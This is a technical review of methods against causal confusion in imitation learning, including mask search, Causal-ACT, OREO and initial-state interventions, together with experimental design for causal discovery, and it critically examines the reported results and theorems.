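| Every cause affects the return, and one mask is best (policy execution) | The search drops harmless habits or chooses among equally good masks | Ties show up in repeated runs, but only the expert's responses show which inputs the expert used |
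| The expert used nothing unrecorded | The mask can be right and the policy still fail | Only in part, by comparing recorded and randomised responses |
| The causal diagram is correct (π-backdoor) | The guarantee no longer holds, and the chosen inputs may mislead | Only in part, because data can contradict a diagram but cannot prove that it is complete |

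## Can mask search work on camera images?

Mask search assumes that each input represents one factor, as in MountainCar. With camera images, the inputs are pixels, and the same pixel can show a pedestrian in one frame and empty road in the next, so no fixed set of pixels represents the pedestrian.

Some nuisances stay in one place. The brake light always appears in the same part of the driver's view, and the score in Pong never moves on the screen, so hiding those pixels removes the nuisance and little else. Hiding a fixed set of pixels doesn't work for a nuisance that moves, such as a loose object on a table.

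Masking the features of an image network has a similar problem. A feature is a number that the network computes from a patch of pixels. One feature may respond to anything red near the middle of a table, whether it is the cube a robot should pick up or an irrelevant object. A mask can only keep or hide the whole feature, so it treats the cube and the irrelevant object alike.

### Why no mask can separate mixed inputs

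The braking example can show the problem using just two inputs. The pedestrian input is 1 when someone is ahead, and the light input is 1 when the brake light is on. Suppose the network receives only their sum and their difference (light minus pedestrian). This rotates the two inputs by 45 degrees and scales them by a constant.

| Road | Light | Sum | Difference | Frames out of 200 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
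| Clear | Off | 0 | 0 | 179 | Drives on |
| Pedestrian | Off | 1 | −1 | 1 | Brakes |
| Clear | On | 1 | 1 | 1 | Drives on |
| Pedestrian | On | 2 | 0 | 19 | Brakes |

The rotation loses no information, because half of the sum minus the difference is the original pedestrian input. But none of the masks now does what hiding the light did before:

- A policy that sees both numbers can recover the light as easily as the pedestrian, so it can still learn to brake when the light is on.
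- A policy that sees only the sum gets a 1 both when a pedestrian has just appeared and when the road has just cleared. Its best prediction in both cases is a 50 per cent chance of braking.
- A policy that sees only the difference gets a 0 both on an empty road and when a pedestrian is ahead with the light on. It brakes about one time in ten in either case.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in the confounded version of MountainCar. They applied one random rotation to the three inputs, trained a new mask-conditioned policy on the rotated inputs and repeated the search. With 30 episodes of policy execution, the reward fell from −137 to −145, meaning the car took 8 steps longer to escape the valley. With 20 expert queries, the reward fell from −140 to −165, meaning it took 25 steps longer.

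The 8-step loss is consistent with the argument, but it is small, and the paper gives no spread for these averages. The loss may be small because the search can always keep all three rotated inputs, which leaves a policy trained with ordinary dropout.

### Unmixing the image first

For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues tried to obtain a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate carries one factor of the scene. They used a β-VAE, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each coordinate of a short code, and the decoder redraws the image from a random draw of that code. Training minimises

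```
reconstruction error + β × KL(distribution of the code ‖ standard normal)
```

The KL term penalizes the encoder for storing information about the image in the coordinates. A coordinate that has the same standard normal distribution for every image adds no penalty, but it carries no information about the image. A larger β increases the penalty, which encourages the encoder to use each coordinate for a separate factor, such as the height of a paddle.

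The KL penalty cannot guarantee that the code separates the factors. Suppose a code stores two factors with equal precision. Rotating its two coordinates by 45 degrees mixes the factors but leaves the KL term unchanged. Drawing on earlier work, Chen and colleagues say that learning a disentangled representation is almost impossible without built-in assumptions.

De Haan and his co-authors trained the encoder on images from both expert and random play, so that it would also cover states the expert never reached. Random play probably also helped by breaking the link between the digit showing the previous action and the rest of the scene. They chose the code length, 30 or 50 coordinates, by eye, as about the fewest that still gave good reconstructions. They then applied the mask to the means of these coordinates.

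This compression lowered reward somewhat even without the planted digit, because the policy had to use a code trained to reconstruct images. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports a reimplementation of the method in which policies using a fixed β-VAE code predicted the expert's actions no better than chance. The ball in Pong covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely raises the reconstruction error, even though a player needs to see it.

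Training the encoder to also predict the expert's action brought results above chance. This may work against disentanglement, because the planted digit also predicts the action, and encoding it separately from the ball doesn't improve that prediction.

The same researchers measured how much a fixed code lowers scores in eight confounded games, using a different encoder. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, policies that trained their own image network averaged 70.8, while policies that used the fixed code averaged 41.3. The fixed code lowered the score in every game except Pong.

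### Causal-ACT: masking features without unmixing them

Chen and colleagues argue that mask search does not need a disentangled representation. Their method, Causal-ACT, adds masks to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a robot policy that predicts a sequence of arm movements at once, here 100 steps. Causal-ACT masks 153,600 image features, 512 at each of 15 × 20 locations, which come from an image network called a ResNet that is trained together with the policy. It never masks the robot's joint positions. Otherwise it follows the 2019 method: it trains the policy with random masks, then searches over masks by running the policy.

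The search ran for 50 iterations, a figure that appears only in the appendix, and each iteration runs one episode.

The experiment used a simulated task for ALOHA, a two-armed robot. The right arm had to pick up a red cube from a random position in a 20 cm square and pass it to the left arm. The reward rose from 1 to 4 as the robot touched the cube, lifted it, attempted the transfer and completed it. A script with access to the full state of the scene generated the demonstrations. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration, with the same colours and positions each time, and the researchers removed them for testing.

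They also compared Causal-ACT with domain randomisation, which varies the scene during training, in this case by changing the number, positions and colours of the extra cubes. Each figure below is the share of test episodes that reached a stage, averaged over three training runs of 50 episodes each.

| Policy, tested without the extra cubes | Touched | Lifted | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
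| Causal-ACT, mask from the search | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Randomisation, always six cubes | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Randomisation, mostly five or six | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Randomisation, usually four to six | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Randomisation, one to six equally often | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

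The paper's text gives Causal-ACT's transfer rate as 0.88, but both results tables give 0.82; 0.88 is the rate for touching the cube. With the six cubes still on the table, the transfer rate was 0.89 for plain ACT and 0.96 for Causal-ACT.

The improvement over plain ACT is large, but it is less clear whether resolving causal confusion produced it. An input that never changes cannot correlate with the expert's actions, so the six cubes were not nuisance variables like the brake light, except to the extent that the arms sometimes hid them from the camera. Plain ACT may have failed because its training images did not include an empty table.

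The results for domain randomisation are consistent with this. Moving and recolouring the cubes while always keeping six of them raised the transfer rate only from 0.23 to 0.34. The rate reached 0.91 when the demonstrations included many tables with just a few cubes.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the six cubes were on the table during the search. If they were, a policy that relied on them could still earn a high reward, so the rewards gave the search little basis for dropping the features that encoded the cubes. If they weren't, Causal-ACT had 50 episodes of experience in the test environment, which none of the other trained policies had.

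### What unique solvability proves

Chen and colleagues base their claim about disentanglement on unique solvability, a concept from the study of causal graphs with cycles, in which variables influence each other in a loop. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that the equations of a graph without cycles always have exactly one solution once the noise is known. With cycles, the equations can have infinitely many solutions, as with x = y and y = x, or none, as with x = y + 1 and y = x.

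Features of one image might influence each other in such loops, and the worry is that the expert's function would then be impossible to pin down. Proposition 1 of the Causal-ACT paper states that the model is nevertheless uniquely solvable with respect to the action A. In other words, there is a function g such that

```
A = g(causes of A, noise)   exactly when   A satisfies its own structural equation
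```

A single variable is uniquely solvable exactly when it has no arrow to itself. In imitation, the only arrows into the action come from the observation, so the action is uniquely solvable.

The proposition is correct, but unique solvability does not imply that a suitable mask exists. Mask search needs a subset of features that captures the causes and leaves out the nuisance. The proposition holds for any set of causes, whether there are three or 153,600, so it cannot show which features are causes. It also holds for the rotated braking example, where the action is exactly (sum − difference)/2, yet no mask removes the light while keeping the pedestrian.

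Part of the trouble is the definition of disentanglement. Chen and colleagues define it as independence between any two features given the previous action, and show that unique solvability does not require this. Mask search doesn't require it either. In MountainCar, position and velocity are related because the car swings back and forth along similar paths, but the search worked because each variable had its own input.

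Independence isn't enough for mask search, either. If a cause and a nuisance are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two numbers that are also independent, but each mixes the cause with the nuisance.

A better defence of Causal-ACT is that its image network learns together with the policy, whereas the rotation in MountainCar was fixed. The network could in principle learn to put the red cube and the other cubes into different features, but nothing in the training objective rewards this. Random masks reward the network for spreading useful information across many features, since each feature is hidden half of the time. If the network also spread information about the extra cubes this way, hiding half of the features would not remove it.

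### How much did the search contribute?

Training with masks seems to account for part of the gain. A random mask, which involves no search and contains no information about causes, raised the transfer rate from 0.23 to 0.48, about two fifths of the improvement to 0.82 with the chosen mask. For lifting the cube, the random mask did almost as well as the chosen one, with a rate of 0.82 compared with 0.84, while plain ACT reached 0.54. The search therefore seems to have helped mainly with the handover between the arms.

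Even this extra gain may not come from finding causes. The network may act better under some masks for reasons unrelated to the extra cubes, and a search of 50 trials could find a mask that happens to work well. Fifty trials are far too few to estimate a weight for each of the 153,600 features. The paper also reports no spread across the three training runs, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.82 could be partly due to chance.

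The near-total failure with nothing masked is only weak evidence that the features the mask hides were harmful. Standard dropout scales up the remaining features during training to make up for the missing ones. Causal-ACT's published algorithm has no such correction, so a policy with nothing masked receives about twice as many active features as in training.

An experiment on the trained policy would be more informative. The researchers could keep the red cube still, move one of the other cubes, and measure how much the predicted actions change, first under the chosen mask and then under several random masks. If the search had found the causes, the actions should change less under the chosen mask. The researchers could also read the script that controlled the expert to see which parts of the scene it used, so this is one of the few image tasks where they could check a causal claim against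 the truth.

### Hiding whole objects

OREO, the method introduced in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, replaces the search with random masks that hide something closer to an object. It first trains a VQ-VAE, which divides an image into a grid and gives each cell one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code or similar ones. While the policy is learning, OREO selects each code with probability 1/2 and hides all the cells that have a selected code. After training, the policy sees the whole image.

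OREO can therefore hide the whole planted digit at once. When ordinary dropout hides one feature of the digit, neighbouring features still reveal the digit. Unlike the fixed codes discussed earlier, the VQ-VAE is used only to choose what to hide, and the policy trains its own image network.

Park, Seo and colleagues tested OREO on 27 confounded Atari games. On a scale where a human player scores 100, OREO's mean score was 105.6, compared with 73.2 for plain cloning and 79.0 for dropout. The medians were closer, at 51.2 for OREO and 44.1 for plain cloning, so a few games account for much of the difference. Hiding random square blocks of features, without regard to objects, gave a mean of 91.7, which is more than half of OREO's average gain over plain cloning.

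OREO also helped on ordinary images without a planted digit. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it raised the success rate from 43 to 70 per cent on routes with one turn and from 18 to 30 per cent on routes with moving obstacles.

OREO encourages the policy to use every object, including the nuisances, and the braking example shows a possible side effect. Suppose training hides the pedestrian and the brake light independently, each half of the time, and the policy isn't told what is hidden. When the policy sees a light and no pedestrian, the pedestrian is usually there but hidden, so a perfectly trained policy brakes with probability 0.90. On the road, the car would brake for every pedestrian, which is an improvement, but it would keep braking for nine or ten frames on average after the road had cleared, because it would be responding to its own brake light. Park, Seo and colleagues acknowledge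 that OREO does not identify cause and effect.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gains for OREO in an independent comparison using human demonstrations on 15 Atari games. OREO improved on plain cloning by an average of 11.3 per cent in the confounded versions, but did worse than plain cloning in four of the games.

### Asking the demonstrator what matters

GABRIL itself trains the image network to be most active where the player was looking, which raised the average gain in the confounded games to 27.1 per cent. Adding OREO raised it to 29.3 per cent. GABRIL assumes that nuisances do not attract the player's gaze, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that this is not always true.

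People can also point out the relevant objects. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a human teacher attaches markers to them and describes them in words during the demonstrations. For example, if a cup always stands next to a bowl, the robot cannot learn from the recordings alone whether to reach for the cup or for a spot beside the bowl, so the teacher can put a marker on the cup. Both methods use information about what the expert relied on, while Causal-ACT's search uses reward.

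*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to Causal-ACT, also replaces the search with information about objects. The team trained ACT on 100 clean demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks, then added distracting objects and containers at test time, the reverse of the change Chen and colleagues made. In the harder task, where both the object and the container could be anywhere, plain ACT succeeded in 99.7 per cent of clean trials but 14.0 per cent of trials with distractors.

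With three distractors of the target's colour, the robot picked up the right object only 39.2 per cent of the time, but when it did, it lifted and placed the object almost as reliably as before. Containers of the same shape as the target caused mistakes in placing instead.

Chavan and colleagues modified ACT by pasting artificial distractors into the training images, training part of the network's attention to follow the relevant object, and giving the policy a small picture of the target.

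| Success with distractors | Simulation, fixed container | Simulation, random container | Real robot, fixed container | Real robot, random container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ACT | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pasted distractors only | 100.0% | 64.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| All three changes | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The small picture gives the policy information that plain ACT never receives, so the last row is not a like-for-like comparison. The row for pasted distractors is fairer, and it shows how much varied training images can help without any search. Chavan and colleagues did not test Causal-ACT, so nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

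Their measurements also show that ignoring distractors is not enough. In the harder task, the internal state of the policy trained only with pasted distractors changed least when distractors appeared. But that state held less information about the container's position, and the policy placed the object correctly in 66.3 per cent of the trials in which it had lifted it. The policy with all three changes reacted slightly more to distractors and placed the object correctly every time. These are correlations across three policies, but they suggest a risk for mask search too, because a mask that hides every trace of a distractor may also hide some of the geometry the robot needs.

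The relevant object also changes during the task, from the thing the robot picks up to the container the robot puts it in. Causal-ACT uses one mask for the whole episode, so the mask has to keep both objects.

Sometimes an object that causes the expert's actions also gives the policy a misleading signal. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that pack a fast-food order. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one first. The policies learned to treat the sight of one remaining burger as the signal for the next step, even when they had not packed the other. The robot has to see the burger to pick it up, so hiding it would remove the misleading signal but also make the task impossible.

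## What can be learned without querying the expert or seeing rewards?

An experimenter who cannot query the expert or measure rewards may still be able to choose the starting state of each demonstration. For example, a simulator can put the car and the pedestrian anywhere before the driver takes over. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this control to choose a mask. They randomize the starting state, let the expert do the task as usual, and identify the observations through which the starting state could have influenced the expert's actions. The mask keeps those observations and hides the rest.

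This requires new demonstrations from the expert, because the starting states in existing recordings are rarely random. But the expert only has to do the task, and finding the mask doesn't require running a half-trained policy in the environment.

### From the starting state to the action

In this method, the state S consists of the variables that govern the physics, such as a cart's position and velocity. The experimenter must know S at the start of every run. The observations O are the coordinates of a β-VAE encoding of the camera image.

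If the expert responds to an observation that reflects the state, there is a chain S → O → A. Changing the starting state should then change both the observation and the action. The algorithm looks for these two traces, taking each observation in turn:

1. Pick one variable of the starting state and test whether it is statistically dependent on the observation in the first frame.
2. Test whether the same variable is dependent on any part of the expert's action in the first H steps, where H is the reaction horizon.
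3. If both tests find a dependence, call the observation a potential cause and keep it.
4. If no variable of the starting state passes both tests, hide the observation for the whole episode.

With four state variables, three observations, one action and H = 3, this takes 4 × (3 + 3) = 24 tests. With 30 observations, it would take only 132. Each test uses one pair of values from each run, so 1,000 runs give 1,000 independent pairs per test.

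Pfrommer and colleagues apply the mask by setting the hidden coordinates to zero and redrawing each image with the decoder. They then clone the expert from the redrawn images. If the mask hides the colour of a marker, for example, the marker should have the same colour in every image the policy receives.

The algorithm never compares an observation with an action directly, so it can rule out an observation but cannot confirm that the expert used it.

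### An example with a shared random seed

Suppose an unrecorded coin toss decides whether each episode in a driving simulator starts in town or in the country. Pfrommer and colleagues call this kind of hidden randomness the random seed, W. In town, there is a pedestrian ahead in 80 per cent of starts and, independently, the brake light is on in 80 per cent. In the country, both figures are 20 per cent. The expert brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian and ignores the light.

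```
ordinary starts:   W ──► S (pedestrian) ──► A (brake)     W ──► O (light)
random starts:     coin ──► S (pedestrian) ──► A (brake)  W ──► O (light)
```

The experimenter intervenes by tossing a second coin to decide whether to place a pedestrian on the road. In 200 episodes, the expected numbers of first frames are:

| First frame | Ordinary starts | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light on | 68 | 50 |
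| Pedestrian, light off | 32 | 50 |
| Clear road, light on | 32 | 50 |
| Clear road, light off | 68 | 50 |

With ordinary starts, the light is on in 68 per cent of starts with a pedestrian and 32 per cent of those without. The pedestrian is therefore related to both the light and the braking, so the algorithm keeps the light. With random starts, the light is on half the time whether or not there is a pedestrian, so the algorithm hides it. The pedestrian's appearance in the camera image depends on whether a pedestrian is present in both kinds of start, so the algorithm always keeps it.

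The experiment works only in the first frame. One frame later, the light shows whether the expert braked at the start. That decision depended on the pedestrian, so the light and the pedestrian are related no matter how the episode began. As Pfrommer and colleagues point out, almost all variables after the first step have some common cause in the past.

### Why the starting state is not an instrument

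The design resembles instrumental variable regression, which measures the effect of one variable on another using a third, the instrument. A valid instrument influences the outcome only through the variable under study. The starting state doesn't meet this condition because it can influence the action through several observations at once.

Suppose moving a pedestrian one metre closer makes the driver press the brake two units harder. It also moves the pedestrian four pixels down the image and lengthens the pedestrian's shadow by two pixels. Dividing the change in braking by the change in the image gives half a unit per pixel for the pedestrian and one unit per pixel for the shadow, even though the driver ignores the shadow. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore treat a dependence on the starting state only as evidence of a potential cause, and their algorithm would keep both the pedestrian and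 the shadow.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use instruments taken from the history of each episode. Their method deals with hidden confounders, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues want to remove a nuisance that the imitator can see.

### Hoeffding's test and the threshold

The tests need to detect dependence of any shape. Ordinary correlation would miss a marker that lights up whenever a cart is far from the centre on either side, because the effects on the two sides cancel. Pfrommer and colleagues use a test that Hoeffding (1948), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Independence*, based only on the rank order of the values. It compares how often two variables are low together with how often this would happen if they were independent:

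```
D = average over the data of (F(x, y) - F_X(x) × F_Y(y))²
```

F(x, y) is the share of pairs in which the first value is at most x and the second is at most y. F_X(x) and F_Y(y) are the shares for each variable alone. At the two medians, for example, F_X × F_Y is a quarter. F is also a quarter if the variables are independent, but it is a half if they always rise together.

D is zero for independent variables and 1/30 for variables that always rise together. The SAS software manual *The CORR Procedure* defines D with an extra factor of 30, so that complete dependence scores 1. Pfrommer and colleagues give a range of −0.5 to 1, which matches this version. Estimates can be negative because they vary by chance around the true value.

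Because of this chance variation, the algorithm needs a threshold, γ, above which it declares two variables dependent. Even-Zohar (2020), in *independence*, gives the distribution of the estimate for independent variables in large samples. This distribution implies that with a threshold of zero, the algorithm would wrongly declare more than a third of independent pairs dependent, no matter how many runs the experimenter collected.

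Pfrommer and colleagues set γ to 0.001 for their first task, which had 1,000 expert runs. By the same distribution, an independent pair would exceed this threshold about 4 per cent of the time. A nuisance variable tested against four state variables that all affect the expert's actions would therefore have roughly a one-in-six chance of staying in the mask by accident. Pfrommer and colleagues used a threshold because the encoder never separates the factors perfectly, so the coordinate for the marker may contain some information about the pole's position.

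A positive threshold can also hide true causes that the starting state affects only weakly. For two normally distributed variables, a correlation of about 0.06 gives a D of 0.001. If the effect is weaker than this, the algorithm will tend to hide the cause, and more data will make that outcome more likely.

### What the theorems guarantee

Pfrommer and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The causal graph is the same at every time step, so an experiment on the first step also applies to later ones.
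- The expert responds only to observations that some state variable influences.
- If an observation influences any later action, it also influences one within the reaction horizon.
- The variables have smooth probability distributions, which change gradually when the experimenter changes other variables.

They also assume that the graph under ordinary starts is faithful, and that the random starts can fall anywhere in the state space.

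The second assumption rules out in advance any cause that does not depend on a recorded state variable, so the list of state variables has to be complete. If a driver really did brake in response to the dashboard light, and the light did not depend on any of these variables, the algorithm would hide a true cause. In one of the test tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, and Pfrommer and colleagues included the target's position in the state to satisfy this assumption. If they had left it out, the algorithm could have hidden the target.

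Theorem 1 states that the algorithm keeps every true cause, with a probability that approaches one as the number of runs grows. The proof begins with the chain from a starting-state variable through the observation to the action. For any fixed seed, faithfulness guarantees that changing the state variable changes the observation. Over many runs, though, the seed varies, and the changes could cancel. If they cancelled exactly for one range of seeds, widening the range slightly would add seeds whose effects did not cancel. Exact cancellation is therefore possible only for isolated ranges, which the theorem excludes. The same argument applies to the action, and Hoeffding's test then detects both dependences. (The printed theorem ends by saying that the condition for hiding the observation is true, but the proof correctly shows that it is false.)

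This works only if the random starts vary. If every run began in the same state, nothing could depend on that state, and the algorithm would hide everything.

The last step of the proof also requires more than the algorithm provides. Hoeffding's test detects any D above zero given enough runs, but the algorithm requires D to exceed γ. For the theorem to hold, an experimenter would have to lower γ towards zero as the number of runs grew, but slowly enough that γ stayed above the chance variation in D.

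Theorem 2 states that, given unlimited data, if the algorithm correctly hides an observation under ordinary starts, it will also hide it under random starts. Randomising the start only deletes arrows from the graph, so it cannot create a new connection between the starting state and the observation.

Proposition 3 describes a case where randomising the starting state improves the mask. In this case, only the seed influences a particular observation, and the seed also influences a starting-state variable that leads to an action. The algorithm keeps this observation with ordinary starts but hides it with random ones, as with the brake light in the example.

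These guarantees protect against the most harmful error, which is hiding something the expert needed. If every observation depends on the starting state, the mask hides nothing, and the result is close to ordinary cloning from redrawn images.

The smoothness assumption is the hardest to meet in a simulator, where one variable often determines another exactly. Even-Zohar describes a relation in which, two thirds of the time, one variable is an exact function of the other, yet Hoeffding's D is zero. Such cases are contrived, and later versions of Hoeffding's test detect every dependence between continuous variables with a similar amount of computation. Pfrommer and colleagues leave these versions to future work.

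### CartPole and Reacher

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with an added marker that showed the expert's previous action. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A square in the corner of the image changed from green to red depending on the last force applied to the cart. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. The marker was a red dot whose horizontal and vertical positions showed the last torque at each joint.

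| | CartPole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 6 |
| Coordinates in the encoding | 3 | 12 |
| Random runs to train the encoder | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expert runs | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Steps in a full expert run | 100 | 200 |

In CartPole, the third coordinate encoded the colour of the square. Its D was below 0.001 for all four state variables, so the algorithm hid it. The other two coordinates each mixed the cart's position with the pole's angle. This did no harm because the expert needed both variables, and the mask kept both coordinates.

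Pfrommer and colleagues then compared three cloned policies, averaging over five training runs. One saw the marker, one used the mask the algorithm had found, and one saw images with a white square painted over the marker by hand. In both tasks, the masked policy did far better than the one that saw the marker. In CartPole it came close to the policy that saw the white square, but in Reacher a gap remained. They attribute the gap to imperfect separation of factors in the encoding. They report these results only as curves and did not compare the method with mask search, dropout or a random mask.

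The marker was also unusually easy to detect. The algorithm tests only the first frame, when no action has happened yet for the marker to show. According to the appendix, the researchers filled this gap with a random action, which in CartPole was a force drawn uniformly between −25 and 25. The marker was therefore independent of the starting state by construction. It would have been just as independent under ordinary starts, provided the simulator drew the marker and the starting state separately.

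The experiments show that the algorithm can find a marker of this kind in encoded images, and that hiding the marker helps. Pfrommer and colleagues report no test without a randomised start, so we can't tell whether randomising it made any difference. A fairer test of Proposition 3 would start episodes in the middle of a task, with a marker and a state that both depend on the same seed.

An empty first frame can also cause the opposite error, where the algorithm hides an input the expert uses. Suppose one input is the speed of the car ahead, calculated from two successive images. The first frame has no earlier image, so the input might be zero there in every run. The algorithm would then hide it even if the driver relied on it throughout. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the state influences the input at every step except the first.

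### Starts that nobody can choose freely

Random starts are harder to arrange outside a simulator. The theorem requires starting states from the whole state space, which for a car would include travelling at full speed a metre from a pedestrian. Experimenters could leave out the dangerous states, but the algorithm could then miss an input that matters only in those states, such as a collision alarm.

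A physical system may also fail to reach the chosen state exactly. *Identifying Causal Structure in Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes a related method for finding which variables in a machine influence one another. The method runs the machine twice, changing one initial condition and keeping the others the same, and its experiment design allows for a controller that can only approximately reach the chosen start. A small error does no harm to the mask if the experimenter measures the actual starting state and the error is unrelated to the observations. But if a slippery floor shifts the robot's starting position and also brightens the camera image, it restores the hidden link between state and observation.

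Another link can arise if a controller drives the robot arm to a random position before the operator takes over, because the last command then depends on that position. In the first frame, a display of the previous command would therefore depend on the starting state, and the algorithm would keep it. The random first action in CartPole and Reacher avoided this problem.

Many natural nuisance variables depend on the starting state. In the maze that Tagor and colleagues used, randomising the robot's initial direction would change both the compass reading and the expert's first moves, so the algorithm would keep the compass reading even though the wind makes it misleading.

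## How should a limited number of experiments be chosen?

Every experiment described so far uses up something scarce, such as an episode, an expert's answer or a new demonstration. Researchers in causal discovery have worked out how to learn the most from a few experiments, although most of them study a harder problem than the imitator's, because they want to find the causal relations among all the variables.

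### What general experimental design offers

One laborious way to find a whole causal graph is to take each pair of variables and vary one while holding all the others fixed, then repeat this for every setting of the others. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, report that this takes at least 295,245 experiments in the worst case for ten genes with three levels of activity each. They prove that N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables when N is above 2, even if each experiment randomises only one variable, which means setting its value by chance, independently of everything else.

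In each experiment, any variable that changes with the randomised one must be its effect. Among the remaining variables, independence tests show which pairs have a direct link, but often not its direction. With N variables, N − 1 experiments randomise at least one member of every pair, which settles the directions. The proof assumes unlimited data, faithfulness, no hidden confounders, no feedback loops and the ability to randomise any variable. Using earlier results to choose each experiment cannot reduce the number needed in the worst case.

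Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that if each experiment can randomise several variables together, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to recover the causal structure among N variables, with log₂(N) rounded down. For example, 30 inputs and one action make 31 variables, which can be numbered from 0 to 30 in five-digit binary. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. This takes five experiments, compared with 30 if each input is randomised separately.

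An experimenter may be unable to afford even that many. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2018), in *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, suppose that the budget covers k experiments, each on one variable, and that the experimenter must choose all k in advance. Recordings first show which variables have direct links and reveal some of the directions. The method then looks for the set S of k variables that maximises

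```
D(S) = average number of further directions that randomising S would reveal,
       taken over every graph that fits the recordings
```

There are usually too many sets to compare, so the method is greedy: it adds one variable at a time, always the one that raises D the most. This works well because D is submodular, which means that adding a variable to a set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first:

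```
D(S + v) − D(S)  ≥  D(T + v) − D(T)     whenever T contains S
```

D also never falls as the set grows. For a function that has both properties and is zero for the empty set, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. For tree-shaped graphs, Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019), in *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, add an exact method that maximises the number of directions revealed in the worst case.

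Counting directions treats every link as equally interesting and assumes unlimited samples from each experiment. Agrawal, Squires and colleagues (2019), in *ABCD-Strategy*, drop both restrictions. The experimenter names a feature f of the graph, such as the direct causes of one variable, and the method chooses the experiments E that maximise

```
U(E) = uncertainty about f now − average uncertainty about f after the results of E
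```

Uncertainty here means entropy, and the experimenter has a fixed number of samples and rounds. The method may repeat an experiment that is very informative but noisy, whereas a rule that counts new directions never would.

For example, the method can find the unknown source of a chain of 15 variables in which all the arrows point away from the source. Randomising the middle variable shows which side the source is on, because only the neighbours further from the source respond. This leaves at most seven candidates. Repeating the step leaves at most three, then one, so three experiments are enough if the data are ample. On 50 random chains of 11 variables, with only 30 samples each, Agrawal and colleagues found that their method greatly reduced the uncertainty every time, while a typical run of random experiments barely reduced it. They prove the 63 per cent guarantee only when f is the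 whole graph, and conjecture that it holds for other features.

Elrefaey and Pan (2025), in *From Observation to Orientation*, choose experiments one round at a time using integer programming, a technique for optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints. They maximise the number of uncertain links whose status the next round would update, and the constraints can include a budget and a limit on how many variables the experimenter may set at once. In a network where one variable had 106 links, the method typically needed over 40 fewer rounds than random choice, which rarely selected that variable. In their largest network, where the recordings already revealed many of the links' directions, the method typically saved no rounds.

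### Why imitation needs only one kind of experiment

In imitation learning, every candidate arrow runs from an input to the action, and the arrows among the inputs don't matter. This makes two of these objectives useless. The one from Ghassami and colleagues is zero for every experiment, because the direction of every candidate arrow is already known.

The integer program has a category for links that either run in a known direction or do not exist, which describes every candidate here. But if the experimenter lists only the arrows into the action, every experiment that leaves the action free gets the same score, including one that randomises nothing. This is because Elrefaey and Pan assume faithful data and a perfect test of independence, in which case the recordings alone would show which candidate links exist. As the lane example showed, real demonstrations can violate these assumptions.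 The objective from Agrawal and colleagues fits best, with f set to the direct causes of the action.

The most useful result, from Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines (2010) in *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables*, is that randomising every variable except one target identifies all the direct causes of that target among the randomised variables, even if hidden variables influence several of them. Finding a whole graph this way takes one experiment for each variable, which they call "seldom feasible or economical". An imitator needs only one experiment because its only target is the expert's action.

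For the car, the experimenter would toss a separate coin for each input, build the resulting scene in a simulator and ask the driver what to do. Suppose the inputs are the pedestrian, the brake light and whether the car is moving, and the driver brakes only if there is a pedestrian and the car is moving. The driver then brakes in half of the scenes with a pedestrian and none without one, and in half of the scenes where the car is moving and none where it is still. The driver brakes in a quarter of the scenes whether the light is on or off. Because the coins are independent, no other input can explain these differences. The experimenter therefore finds both of the causes that changing one input at a time missed.

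However, an experiment here means one way of randomising, and it may take many questions. If the driver acts only when k inputs all have particular values, the action appears in one scene in 2ᵏ, or one in four for two inputs and one in 1,024 for ten. Simple averages can also miss a cause, as with the driver who brakes when exactly one of two warning lamps is on. The analyst therefore has to compare combinations of inputs.

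The coin flips will also produce scenes that never occur on the road, such as a brake light that is on while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. The experiment works only if the driver responds to such a scene as they would in traffic. A driver who brakes because the simulator seems broken would make the light look like a cause of braking.

### How many episodes does a mask search need?

The same idea applies to policy execution, where the coins decide which inputs the policy sees and the result concerns the return rather than the expert. Suppose the return follows the linear model except for random variation between episodes, with standard deviation σ.

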